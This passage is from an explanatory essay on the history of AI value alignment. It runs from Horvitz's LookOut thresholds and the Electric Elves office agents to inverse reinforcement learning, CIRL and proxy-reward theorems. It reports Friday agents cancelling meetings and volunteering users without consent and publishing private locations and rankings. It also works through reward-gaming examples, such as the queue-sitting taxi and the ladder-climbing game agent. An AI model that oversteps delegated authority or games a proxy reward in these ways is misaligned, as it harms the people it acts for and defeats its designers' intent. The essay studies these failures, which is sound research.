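The right thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and less when the screen is large enough that a new window doesn't cover the user's work. Failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry. The table applies these changes to the example.

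| Situation | Change in utility | Asks above | Acts above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | None | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| User in a hurry | Missed chance to help falls from 0.25 to 0 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| Larger screen | Unwanted action rises from 0 to 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| User concentrating, question costs more | Unwanted question falls from 0.7 to 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| User concentrating, question and action both cost more | As above, and unwanted action falls from 0 to −0.5 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

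(The negative utility does no harm, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary.)

In the fourth row, lowering the value of an unwanted question makes LookOut stay silent more often, as intended. But it also lowers the threshold for opening the calendar without asking from 0.78 to 0.71, because asking has become less attractive compared with acting. If the value of an unwanted question is below about 0.27, LookOut never asks. A user who is too busy for a question is probably also too busy for an unexpected calendar, so the designer has to change the values of both, as in the last row.

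LookOut could also make its interruptions less disruptive by waiting. Horvitz's team recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. The time increased with the length of the message and then levelled off. LookOut used this pattern to delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading, and it could fit a separate timing model to each user.

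### How well did it work?

Shneiderman ended the 1997 debate by pleading with agent researchers to study "real users doing real tasks". He credited Allen Cypher with an early attempt, a seven-person test of EAGER, a program that offered to take over when it detected the user repeating a sequence of steps. Shneiderman called EAGER's success on two specific tasks encouraging, but said the approach had proved hard to generalise.

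The Wizard of Oz studies observed human advisers, and the timing study measured when users were ready for help. Neither of Horvitz's papers reports how often the finished program guessed correctly, or compares people working with and without it. Horvitz writes that Microsoft spent more than 25,000 hours on usability studies for Office 97 and tested reactions to the Assistant, but he gives no results. The case for LookOut's method therefore rests mainly on the argument from expected utility.

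That argument requires accurate probabilities, and the training messages may have made LookOut's inaccurate. Half of them concerned scheduling, but suppose that only one in ten of a user's real emails does. Without a correction for this difference, a message that LookOut rates at 0.8 has true odds of 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31. In the example above, LookOut would open the calendar when it should have stayed silent. It could partly correct this by learning from the user's own mail. It recorded a message as relevant if the user opened the calendar soon afterwards, but if the user kept appointments in a paper diary, it would have wrongly recorded relevant messages as irrelevant.

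### Who decides what annoyance costs

Even with perfect probabilities, somebody has to supply the utilities. LookOut came with default utilities, which users could replace. Users could instead set the two thresholds directly, much as Lumiere's users could with the volume control.

A threshold is easier to set than several utilities, but it implies a judgment about them. Rearranging the formula for p* gives

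c / b = p* / (1 − p*)

A user who has Lumiere offer help only when it is at least 90% likely to be wanted is treating an unwanted interruption as nine times as bad as a missed chance to help. A 50% threshold treats the two as equally bad. Few users would think of the slider this way, but they can adjust it when the program bothers them, without answering questions about gambles. If they never adjust it, the threshold reflects the designer's guess about how much they mind interruptions.

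The equations also treat each message separately. The tenth interruption in an hour may annoy someone far more than the first, and a user who finally switches LookOut off loses all its later help. Shneiderman made a similar point, that occasional surprises can make users lose trust in a program. A designer could make the penalty for interrupting rise with the number of recent interruptions, but would then have to decide how fast it should rise.

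People may also care about who does the work. LookOut estimated whether the user wanted to schedule something, not whether they wanted LookOut to do it. Shneiderman believed that users want to feel they did the job themselves. If he was right, the utility of acting for someone who has the goal may be less than 1, and the designer can't learn how much less from the text of an email.

Some people wanted a firmer guarantee than a threshold can provide. *How Might People Interact with Agents* (Norman, 1997) says users need to be confident that agents won't take expensive or unwanted actions without explicit permission, and that they can trace and undo what an agent has done. At a probability just above 0.78, LookOut acts without permission even though, in more than one case in five, the user doesn't want the action. This is acceptable mainly because LookOut only prepares a draft that the user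 can throw away. Undoing an action is harder in other programs. Erickson points out that people who didn't start an action may not know what changed or where to find the control that reverses it.

A mistaken decision to ask also did little harm in LookOut. If the user didn't answer, LookOut waited for a time that depended on the probability it had assigned to the goal, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. The email was still there, and the user could click on LookOut's icon later. An unanswered question is more serious when the decision can't wait, as became clear when the Electric Elves agents began handling meetings in a working office.

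## Electric Elves: delegated decisions in a working office

In June 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute put a team of software agents called Electric Elves to work in their own office. In *Electric Elves*, Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues imagined that such agents would one day "facilitate (and sometimes supervise)" all the joint work of an organisation. The USC/ISI project web page, also titled *Electric Elves*, describes about 15 agents, nine of which each acted for one person.

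The personal agents were called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. If a user was running late for a meeting, their Friday could postpone it and notify the other Fridays, which told their users. Friday could also volunteer its user to give a research talk, order the user's lunch and post the user's location on a web page. It contacted people through a dialog box on their workstation, a mobile phone or a Palm VII handheld computer, which could carry a GPS receiver.

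*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) is the main account of the project. Friday's hardest and most frequent decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew better but might not answer when Friday asked. LookOut could withdraw an offer that its user ignored, but while Friday waited for an answer, several colleagues could be sitting in a meeting room.

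### Learned rules and a five-minute limit

The first version of Friday learned when to act alone, using an approach borrowed from CAP, an earlier meeting scheduler. For each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions itself in future. C4.5, a standard learning algorithm, turned the answers into two *decision trees*, which classify situations by a series of tests. The first tree chose an action, and the second determined whether Friday should take it or leave the decision to the user.

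Early tests went well, but when the second tree assigned a decision to the user, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer. When none came, colleagues turned up for meetings and wasted their time. The researchers therefore had Friday act on its own if the user hadn't responded within five minutes. This helped, but once the agents were running 24 hours a day, Scerri and colleagues saw four "dramatic failures".

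| What Friday did | Rule or threshold behind it | Remedy in the next version |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled Milind Tambe's meeting with the division director | A rule that generalised too far from the training examples | A large penalty for wrongly cancelling, so that Friday asks first |
| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting | The five-minute limit, which forced David Pynadath's Friday to choose | Buying more time when Friday's own choice is risky |
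| Delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | A correctly learned rule that ignored the nuisance to everyone else | A rising cost for each delay, which favours one long delay |
| Volunteered Tambe for a talk he didn't want to give | A rule based on too few examples, triggered by the time limit | Buying more time, as for the weekly meeting |

The second tree identified decisions that Friday should leave to the user, but after five minutes the time limit let Friday make them anyway. The limit was also the same for a chat between two colleagues and a meeting with the director.

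The 50 delays had a different cause. A five-minute delay is often sensible, but 50 of them add up to more than four hours, and a rule applied to each delay separately can't account for the total. Scerri and colleagues thought C4.5 might eventually have learned to handle all these cases, but only from a very large amount of training data.

### Planning who decides, and for how long

Their replacement was a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence with two kinds of steps. One gives control of the decision to a person or an agent. The other changes the arrangements with colleagues to allow more time, for instance by postponing the meeting. The sequence stops as soon as whoever has control makes the decision.

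Scerri and colleagues write H for giving control to the human user, A for the agent deciding and D for changing the arrangements. The old rule, in which the agent asks the user, waits up to five minutes and then decides, is H(5)A. Under HDHA, the agent asks the user, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, gives the user more time to answer, and finally decides without the user.

To compare strategies, the designer needs the quality Q of each party's decision, the probability that the user answers at each moment, and the cost W(t) of keeping colleagues waiting until time t. Postponing has its own cost. If decision quality stays constant, the expected utility of asking, waiting until time T and then deciding is

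EU(HA) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_user − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [Q_agent − W(T)]

The integral covers every time t at which the user might answer, and P(t) is the probability density of an answer at t. The last term covers the case where the user does not answer.

Suppose a meeting is due to start at 3:00 and one user hasn't arrived. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a decision by the user is worth 10 points and one by Friday is worth 3. The user can answer only at the end of each five-minute period, with a 50% chance each time, which keeps the sums short. Waiting loses the group a total of 1 point after five minutes, 4 after ten and 9 after fifteen, so the loss grows with the square of the number of periods. Postponing the meeting loses 2 points.

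Friday asks at 3:00. If there is no answer by 3:05, it moves the meeting to 3:15 and keeps the question open, and at 3:15 it decides for itself. Colleagues can do other work until the new starting time, so the waiting cost stays at 1 point. The expected utility is

EU(HDHA) = 0.5 × (10 − 1) + 0.375 × (10 − 1 − 2) + 0.125 × (3 − 1 − 2) = 7.125

The first term is for an answer by 3:05, the second for an answer at 3:10 or 3:15, and the third for no answer.

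The next table compares this plan with simpler ones. In the second column of figures, the user is out with a handheld computer and has only an 8% chance of answering in each period. This roughly matches the average response time of an hour that Scerri and colleagues give for the Palm. In the last column, Friday's own decision is also worth −8, because a mistake would be serious.

| Strategy | User in the office | User away | User away, mistakes expensive |
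|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 3.0 | **3.0** | −8.0 |
| Ask, decide after 5 minutes | 5.5 | 2.6 | −7.6 |
| Ask, decide after 10 minutes | 5.8 | 0.3 | −9.0 |
| Ask, postpone after 5 minutes, decide at 3:15 | **7.1** | 1.7 | **−6.9** |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | 4.0 | −290 | −290 |

The old five-minute rule isn't the best choice in any of the three situations, although it is always close to the best when the user is away. Waiting indefinitely is tolerable in the office but disastrous elsewhere.

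If Friday can't postpone and the user is in the office, it should stop waiting after ten minutes. Each further period of waiting has a 50% chance of replacing a 3-point decision with a 10-point one, an average gain of 3.5 points. Waiting loses 1 point in the first period, 3 in the second and 5 in the third, so the third isn't worthwhile. If the chance of an answer is only 8%, the average gain falls to 0.56 points, and Friday shouldn't ask at all unless a mistake would lose many points.

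If every period of waiting did the same harm and the chance of an answer never changed, this comparison would come out the same way each time, and an agent that was right to ask would be right to wait until it got an answer. Scerri and colleagues prove a general version of this result, so a time limit needs a justification, such as each period of waiting doing more harm than the last.

They also show that a postponement is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected cost of waiting by more than its own cost. In their example, where the cost of waiting rises exponentially, postponing is most useful when the chance of an answer is moderate, because a user who is about to respond doesn't need the extra time and one who rarely responds is unlikely to use it.

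No single strategy is best in every situation. Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, and in 70% of cases the best strategy transferred control more than once. When waiting did very little harm, it was usually enough to hand the decision to the best decision-maker and leave it there. When waiting did a lot of harm, the best strategy was usually to give that person a short time to decide and then take control back.

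### From strategies to a policy

Users moved around during the day, which changed how likely they were to answer quickly, so a strategy chosen in the morning could be wrong by the afternoon. Scerri and colleagues therefore modelled each meeting as a Markov decision process. Its states recorded details such as the time relative to the meeting, the user's location, any answer from the user and the number of earlier delays. The model had 2,800 states for each meeting, mainly because it divided time very finely. Standard algorithms then found the best action in each state, such as asking the user, waiting, delaying the meeting or announcing that the user wouldn't attend. Under one of the resulting policies, Friday could ask the user, wait when no answer came, and then delay the meeting by 15 minutes on its own.

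In simplified form, the reward is

R = value of the user's answer − λ₁ × cost of rescheduling − λ₂ × cost of colleagues' waiting + λ₃ × value of the meeting − cost of asking

The penalty for rescheduling depends on factors including the number of people attending and the length of the delay, and it becomes infinite at the fourth delay. A message to a mobile phone carries a larger penalty than a dialog box. The meeting has some value without the user and more if the user attends.

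The model uses the user's location to predict when they will arrive, a surrogate of the kind Shapiro and Shachter described. It also assumes that the user's answers are always correct, so a user who requests a 15-minute delay is expected to arrive exactly 15 minutes late. If the user habitually underestimates travel time, asking is less valuable than the model predicts, and the group may still have to wait after the delay.

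The designers set the weights. In the deployed system, the weight on rescheduling was 2, the weight on waiting was 1, and the value of the meeting without the user was 0.25. Scerri and colleagues varied these numbers one at a time and counted the states in which the policy chose each action. Small changes around the deployed values made little difference, but at other values the policy could change abruptly.

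Friday asked its user most often when the penalty for rescheduling a meeting was moderate. If the penalty was low, a mistaken delay did little harm and Friday could act alone. If it was very high, Friday could confidently rule out a delay, so again it had little reason to ask. A designer who raises the penalty to make an agent more careful about postponing meetings may therefore find that it consults its user less.

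### What users could forbid

Some users wanted more control over Friday than the weights gave them. Scerri and colleagues let them forbid or require particular situations or actions. Several users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. A user who knew they would always answer when in the office could also require Friday to ask them whenever they were there at the time of a meeting.

These constraints take priority over the reward. The planning algorithm first avoids whatever the user has forbidden, then satisfies as many requirements as it can, and then maximises expected utility. This order resembles Weld and Etzioni's ranking of dont-disturb constraints above the user's goal, and reflects their influence. The later article builds on Pynadath and Tambe's *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2001), which they presented as a response to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms.

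Unlike the softbot's planner, Friday's planner allows for chance. It rejects any action that could lead to a forbidden situation, so it treats a one-in-a-million risk of a forbidden lunchtime meeting the same as a certain one. If it rejects every action available in a situation, it tries to avoid that situation too. Scerri and colleagues prove that the resulting policy never violates a prohibition if the model contains a way to avoid doing so. The proof assumes that the model lists every possible event.

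The users supplied ten constraints between them. These removed 1,180 of the 2,760 states in the version the researchers tested and reduced the average number of available actions in the remaining states from about 3.3 to 2.5. No single user was able or willing to supply that many, so most of Friday's behaviour still depended on the designers' reward function.

### Seven months of use

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000. Their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings and made many thousands of decisions about whether to act, ask or wait. Some users had fewer than 20 meetings and others more than 250. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed, counting regular meetings cancelled for reasons such as travel. The agents usually made at least half of those changes without the user's involvement.

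The agents also ran seven auctions to choose speakers for research meetings. Each Friday agent could bid for its user, stating whether the user was able and willing to give the talk. An agent picked the speaker in five auctions, and people decided the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. One auction closed after only four bids, and another went to someone listed as willing but not able.

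Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the four failures. Its remaining mistakes were usually small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. Group members ordered lunch through Friday so often that the owner of a local Subway joked about advertising to computers, and they sent very few emails about delayed meetings.

This is good evidence that people could live with such agents for months, which no simulation could have shown. It is weaker evidence that the Markov model caused the improvement. The researchers replaced the old version with the new one instead of running the two side by side, and the ban on a fourth delay would by itself have prevented a repeat of the 50 delays. Some users also began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. That reduces mistakes without improving the agent's judgment.

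The users were a research group at the institute that built the system, and they included Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe. They probably understood Friday's behaviour better than ordinary office workers would, and had more patience with it. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that because users' feedback is subjective, it is hard to tell whether a decision was the best one. Ten people and 700 meetings were also too few to reveal much about rare errors. If Friday had a 1 in 1,000 chance per meeting of doing something disastrous, there would be about a 50% chance of seeing no disaster in 700 meetings.

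The comparisons with simpler strategies are mostly calculations. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the model assigns a utility of 14.8 to deciding at once, 41.9 to asking and then deciding, 42.05 to asking, postponing the meeting and then deciding, and −277 to waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting with the user outside the department, deciding at once and asking before deciding both score 14.6, while waiting indefinitely scores about −2 × 10¹⁷. That loss is unrealistically large for an office meeting and mainly reflects the assumption that the penalty for waiting rises exponentially.

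Scerri and colleagues found that the Markov policies matched the model's recommendations almost exactly if they ignored any postponements before the first question. But in four of the six situations they compared, the policy postponed the meeting twice before asking the user, a considerable difference for the user's coworkers. The match also can't validate assumptions that the policies and the model share, such as the value of a user's answer.

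In the auctions, conditions varied little from one research meeting to the next, so the model predicted that a single strategy would be enough. The researchers wrote "wait for the team leader, then decide" in three lines of code and tested it on the records of three past auctions. The Markov version had closed them with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time remaining, and the three-line version would have closed them with 26%, 20% and 23% remaining. For a four-day auction, the largest of these differences is about six hours. The Markov version thus had little advantage in timing here. It was mainly useful for meetings, where the user's location and how much a delay mattered changed from case to case.

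### The user's interests and the group's

Shapiro and Shachter's proof covered one user and one agent. Each Friday represented one person, but its reward function was designed to maximise the team's utility. The user's interests and the team's could conflict whenever the user was late. A user might want everyone to wait 20 minutes, while five colleagues would rather start. Friday's choice depended on the weights its designers gave to rescheduling, waiting and the user's presence. When Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for rescheduling, Friday delayed meetings less and announced more often that its user wouldn't attend, which gave the user less time to get there.

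A user who disliked this could add a constraint, which took precedence over expected utility. For example, a user could require Friday to ask before taking any action, even when the user was away and unlikely to answer. Colleagues would then have to wait, however heavily the reward function weighted the delay. The system therefore put the group first unless a user had added a constraint. It had no way to decide whether a constraint was fair to the others.

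Auctions raised the opposite problem, since the group needed a speaker and might choose someone who didn't want to speak. Each Friday could report its user's willingness as well as ability, which gave users some protection if the report was correct. Scerri and colleagues also recognised that a series of individually reasonable choices could assign the same person week after week, and wanted the team leader to be able to step in. The leader had to judge how to share the burden, because the reward covered only the quality of the next talk and the time to prepare it.

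The web page of locations saved people from having to look for one another, but users felt they had less privacy. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the deployment as Incident 44. Its entry includes two breaches of office norms, in which the agents published people's locations and revealed a ranking of employees' value that they used to resolve conflicts between meetings.

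*Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) later drew lessons from the project about adjustable autonomy, privacy and social norms. It appeared in *AI Magazine* Vol. 29 No. 2, an issue that Shapiro introduced with Mehmet Göker and that also contained an article by Schoppers. The ranking is probably the hardest of these problems to remove by design. An agent deciding whether a meeting should wait for someone must estimate how much that person's presence is worth, and people who work with the agent every day may be able to infer the estimate from its decisions even if nobody publishes it.

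## How later alignment research used or rediscovered these ideas

When colleagues infer from Friday's decisions how much a person's presence matters, they are working backwards from behaviour to a reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated this kind of inference as a mathematical problem in 2000, and later alignment researchers often cite their work. Shapiro and Shachter's paper had far less visible influence, although several later results closely resemble theirs.

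### Working out a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reversed this. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour maximises. A reward function R explains a policy π if, in every state s, no other action a would do better than the one the policy picks:

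Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a)

Here Q is the long-run value of an action, as in Icarus.

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so explains any behaviour.

More plausible candidates also cause trouble. Suppose a program watches a passenger choose between the fast and smooth taxis from the earlier example, and she always books the smooth one. Arriving on time is worth 100 points to her and feeling sick costs her n points, so the fast ride is worth 90 − 0.5n and the smooth ride 80 − 0.15n. Her bookings show only that n is above about 29, so the program can't tell whether it is 60 or 1,000. Now the company adds a very slow taxi, which arrives on time in 70% of rides and makes 5% of passengers sick. If n is 60, she should stay with the smooth taxi, which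 is worth 71 to her against 67 for the slow one. If n is 1,000, the slow taxi is far better for her.

Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by preferring rewards that most clearly separate the observed behaviour from the alternatives. In this example, the gap between the smooth and fast rides grows with n, so the program would choose the largest n its designer allowed, and might then send the slow taxi to someone who doesn't want it.

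Asking the passenger whether she would take the slow taxi would help a great deal, because if she says no, n must be below 100. Chajewska and colleagues' program picked its questions for their effect on the decision. An IRL program saves the person's time by not asking questions, but it has to rely on whatever choices the person happened to face. It also assumes that people act optimally, so if the passenger books the smooth taxi only because it comes first in the list, the program will count her habit as a preference.

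Pat Langley, who worked with Shapiro on Icarus, edited the conference volume that contains Ng and Russell's paper. This connects the two groups, but it isn't evidence that either influenced the other.

### Who first wrote about "value alignment"

The term "value alignment" became widespread after Russell (2014), *Of myths and moonshine*, a November 2014 comment on Edge.org. Russell wrote that researchers would have to solve "the value alignment problem" even for relatively unintelligent systems, in a passage that the Future of Humanity Institute quoted. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Value Alignment Problem* credits him with the name.

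Shapiro and Shachter had used "value alignment" in the title of their 2002 paper, twelve years earlier. davidad, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, pointed this out in an answer to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*. He thought it plausible that the paper had led to Russell's phrase, but added "or not" and offered no evidence either way.

In another discussion, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, one contributor remembers Russell suggesting the term in 2014 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's draft research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October and had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November. Another contributor, however, asked Russell at a public event, and he said he hadn't coined the name. He could have picked it up from someone who had read Shapiro and Shachter. But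 "value" and "alignment" are ordinary words, and two people could easily have combined them independently.

The contributor who remembers Russell's suggestion writes that MIRI dropped "value" so that people wouldn't mistake value learning for the whole alignment problem. The contributor also finds "value alignment" confusing because it can suggest that a person and a machine each have values that need reconciling. Shapiro and Shachter meant something close to this. Their abstract describes a principal and an agent "with different value structures", which is how economists see an employer and a salesman.

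According to davidad, the 2002 paper "never really caught on" and had 18 citations when he wrote, some time after October 2020, or about one a year. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers from a field that, by their count, began publishing in earnest around 2015. Their bibliography has no entry for Shapiro, Schoppers or Weld. A database search can miss an old symposium paper, but McKinlay and colleagues also checked the bibliographies of the papers they found and added works that many of them cited. They would probably have found the 2002 paper this way if it had been a common reference.

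### A robot that doesn't know the objective

In another essay on Edge, Russell complained that AI researchers treat the utility function as "exogenously specified", meaning that someone outside the machine supplies it and is blamed if it is wrong. Shapiro and Shachter's proof also relies on a utility function supplied from outside. Russell described inverse reinforcement learning as "the sequential form of preference elicitation" and suggested that a machine should start with very broad assumptions about what people want, then learn more before doing anything serious.

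Russell and three other researchers turned this suggestion into a formal model. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The human knows a parameter θ that determines the reward function, while the robot has only a probability distribution over θ. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions.

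When the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, the human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

A human with θ = 0.52 slightly prefers paperclips. Acting alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would interpret two paperclips as a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 46.8, for a total of 47.84. If she makes one of each, and the robot interprets this as near indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. She loses 0.04 from her own production but gains 3.2 from the robot's. Ordinary IRL rules out this kind of teaching because it assumes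 that people behave as if nobody were learning from them.

To find the best pair of policies, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues converted the game into a partially observable Markov decision process, the model Boutilier had used for interviews. In both cases, the hidden part is what the person wants. The human in this game plans what to reveal, whereas Boutilier's user only answered questions, sometimes wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Boutilier on coordination. Their discussion of the principal-agent problem cites economists and doesn't mention Shapiro and Shachter.

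The calculation was slow because it treated every complete rule for the human as a separate option, where a rule assigns one action to each possible θ. With three actions and ten values of θ, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential growth by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. If the program can work out the best action for each θ separately, it has only 30 combinations to consider. The paper also relaxes the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.

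Uncertainty protects the user only against possibilities the designer has included. Suppose θ covers different weights on punctuality and hard manoeuvres but nothing else. The taxi can still learn to sway, however uncertain it is about these weights. If the passenger objects, it could at most infer that she dislikes arriving on time.

### The missing common frame

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assumed that the human and the robot observe the same state. Shapiro and Shachter had earlier assumed the opposite, and later researchers returned to the problem of differing observations using different approaches.

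Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, showed that inverse reinforcement learning can make systematic errors when the program and the person use different concepts to describe a situation. Suppose a passenger avoids one street because its cobbles make her feel sick, but the taxi's map doesn't record road surfaces. The taxi may infer that she dislikes the neighbourhood, and then take her down a cobbled street somewhere else. Rane and colleagues proposed that a program should infer a person's concepts and values together. In their experiments, people reasoned about others similarly.

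Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) argued in *Goal Alignment* that one reason people ask for the wrong thing is that they have mistaken expectations about what the agent will do. For example, a passenger who asks for the quickest route may be assuming that no taxi would take it at 90 miles per hour. Much of the earlier work had blamed misspecified objectives on the difficulty of writing reward functions.

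Shapiro and Shachter's remedy was to assess the user's utility for each situation the agent can distinguish. Rane and colleagues instead had the program work out which situations the person distinguishes. This leaves less work for the designer but requires a good model of how people form concepts, and it doesn't help when the program lacks the sensors to tell those situations apart.

### Contracts with gaps

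Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, returned to the employer and the salesman. In economics, a *complete* contract specifies the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts almost never do, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield matched the reasons to those that lead designers to misspecify rewards. People who draft contracts can't think of every contingency, just as designers overlook side effects. Some terms are too expensive to write or impossible for a court to check, and some rewards are too expensive to engineer or nobody knows how to implement them. Sometimes both sides leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

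The complete contract corresponds to Shapiro and Shachter's guarantee that suitable features always exist. The guarantee holds in principle because they let the reward depend on everything the agent senses and does, but that also makes it nearly useless in practice.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw one practical lesson from economics. If an employer can measure only one of an employee's two tasks, a strong incentive for that task can draw effort away from the other, so a weaker incentive may be better. This lesson doesn't apply well to the swaying taxi, because removing the reward for punctuality only leaves the taxi indifferent between swaying and driving smoothly. A human driver on a flat wage would probably drive smoothly out of ordinary consideration, which the taxi lacks.

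That difference leads to their main argument, that contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. Their example is a robot that is rewarded only for moving boxes and knocks over a vase in its path. An employer doesn't need to write "don't break the vase" into a human worker's contract. They propose that researchers try to build systems that can fill gaps in the same way, so that designers don't have to try to list every feature that matters.

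### A reward that leaves something out

Russell's 2014 comment also warned that a system whose objective covers only some variables will often push the others to extreme values. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a version of this in 2020. Their world has L attributes that the principal cares about, and the robot's reward, or *proxy*, covers fewer than L of them. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

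1. The principal's utility rises with every attribute.
2. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can grow only if another shrinks.
3. The proxy rises with every attribute it covers.
4. The robot goes on improving the proxy until it reaches the best possible value, or without end if there is no best value.
5. Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
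6. At least one omitted attribute can fall very low.

Under these conditions, optimising the proxy eventually lowers the principal's utility below any given level, regardless of which attributes the proxy covers or how the robot optimises it.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy covers only revenue and quality. With invented starting values, and no attribute allowed below zero, optimisation might go like this:

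| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Early in the run, the proxy and the utility rise together, so a designer who checked the results then would be pleased. The loss here stops at 14.1 only because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. The unlimited loss in the theorem depends on the sixth assumption.

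In the 2002 terminology, structural alignment fails because the robot can affect the principal's utility through attributes that never enter its reward. One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. The principal's utility then depends only on the attributes in the proxy, so a suitable proxy rises exactly when utility does. This restores structural alignment by restricting what the robot may do instead of adding features to its reward. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints also restricted what an agent could do, but a user had to name each condition to protect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot would have to protect things nobody has named, which they admit is hard to build.

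The other remedy is to let the principal replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the example, a designer who looked again midway could stop rewarding further revenue growth.

A designer who followed Shapiro and Shachter's method might avoid the third assumption. Their reward is the user's expected utility given what the agent can sense, which need not keep rising as revenue and quality rise. If attention that doesn't go to revenue and quality always goes to diversity and well-being, expected utility peaks when revenue and quality are both 5, and a system with that reward would stop there. But the reward doesn't make the system use the remaining attention well, so the designer would have to ensure this separately.

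### Complete features, wrong numbers

A reward can also cover everything that matters and still lead to very bad behaviour. Van Roy shows this in his Stanford lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), using a long-run average like the one in Schoppers and Shapiro's method. The following version of his example uses a taxi and invented numbers.

The taxi earns 0 points a minute while driving around empty. Each minute it has a 1% chance of reaching the head of a queue, where it loses 1 point a minute. If it moves on, it earns 20 points for a one-minute fare and goes back to driving around. A full cycle takes 102 minutes on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 a minute. Suppose the designer reasons that queues lead to fares and gives the taxi 1 point for each minute at the head of the queue instead of −1. Moving on now averages 21/102, or about 0.21 points a minute, but staying earns 1 point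 a minute. The taxi therefore stays forever, and its true average is −1 point a minute, the worst possible.

Structural alignment holds because the taxi's reward depends on everything that determines the true score. Functional alignment fails because the reward for one state is wrong. The earlier guarantee, that the user loses at most 2ε when errors are at most ε, also holds. The designer's error was 2 points, so the limit is 4, and the actual loss is about 1.2 points a minute. The guarantee is of little use here, though, because the best policy earns only 0.19.

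Van Roy traces such errors to confusing means with ends, and finds the same confusion in rewards that programs learn from people. In a now common method, a person compares two short records of behaviour, h and h′, and the program fits a reward function so that

P(person prefers h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(h) − R(h′)))

where R(h) is the total reward along h. A one-point advantage then means a 73% chance of being chosen. INCA had learned from the same kind of data, a user's choice between two schedules, with a simpler rule. Van Roy describes an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player has to climb a ladder to get a key. People presumably preferred clips in which the character made progress towards the key, so the program learned to reward being high on the ladder, climbed to the top and stayed there.

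His references include *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* but not Shapiro and Shachter, who had worked on a closely related problem at the same university.

### Incentives in a diagram

In davidad's view, the 2002 paper also anticipated Tom Everitt's use of *causal influence diagrams* in alignment research. Researchers use these diagrams, in which each arrow stands for a cause, to study an agent's incentives.

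In a causal diagram of the taxi, arrows run from driving style to hard manoeuvres, then to nausea, and then to the passenger's utility. If driving style affects nausea only through hard manoeuvres, a reward that includes hard manoeuvres and punctuality satisfies structural alignment. Swaying adds a second route that bypasses hard manoeuvres. The diagram also explains the earlier case in which rough roads both set off the sensor and made passengers sick. Both the road and the driving affected the sensor reading, so once the reading is known, learning about one gives information about the other.

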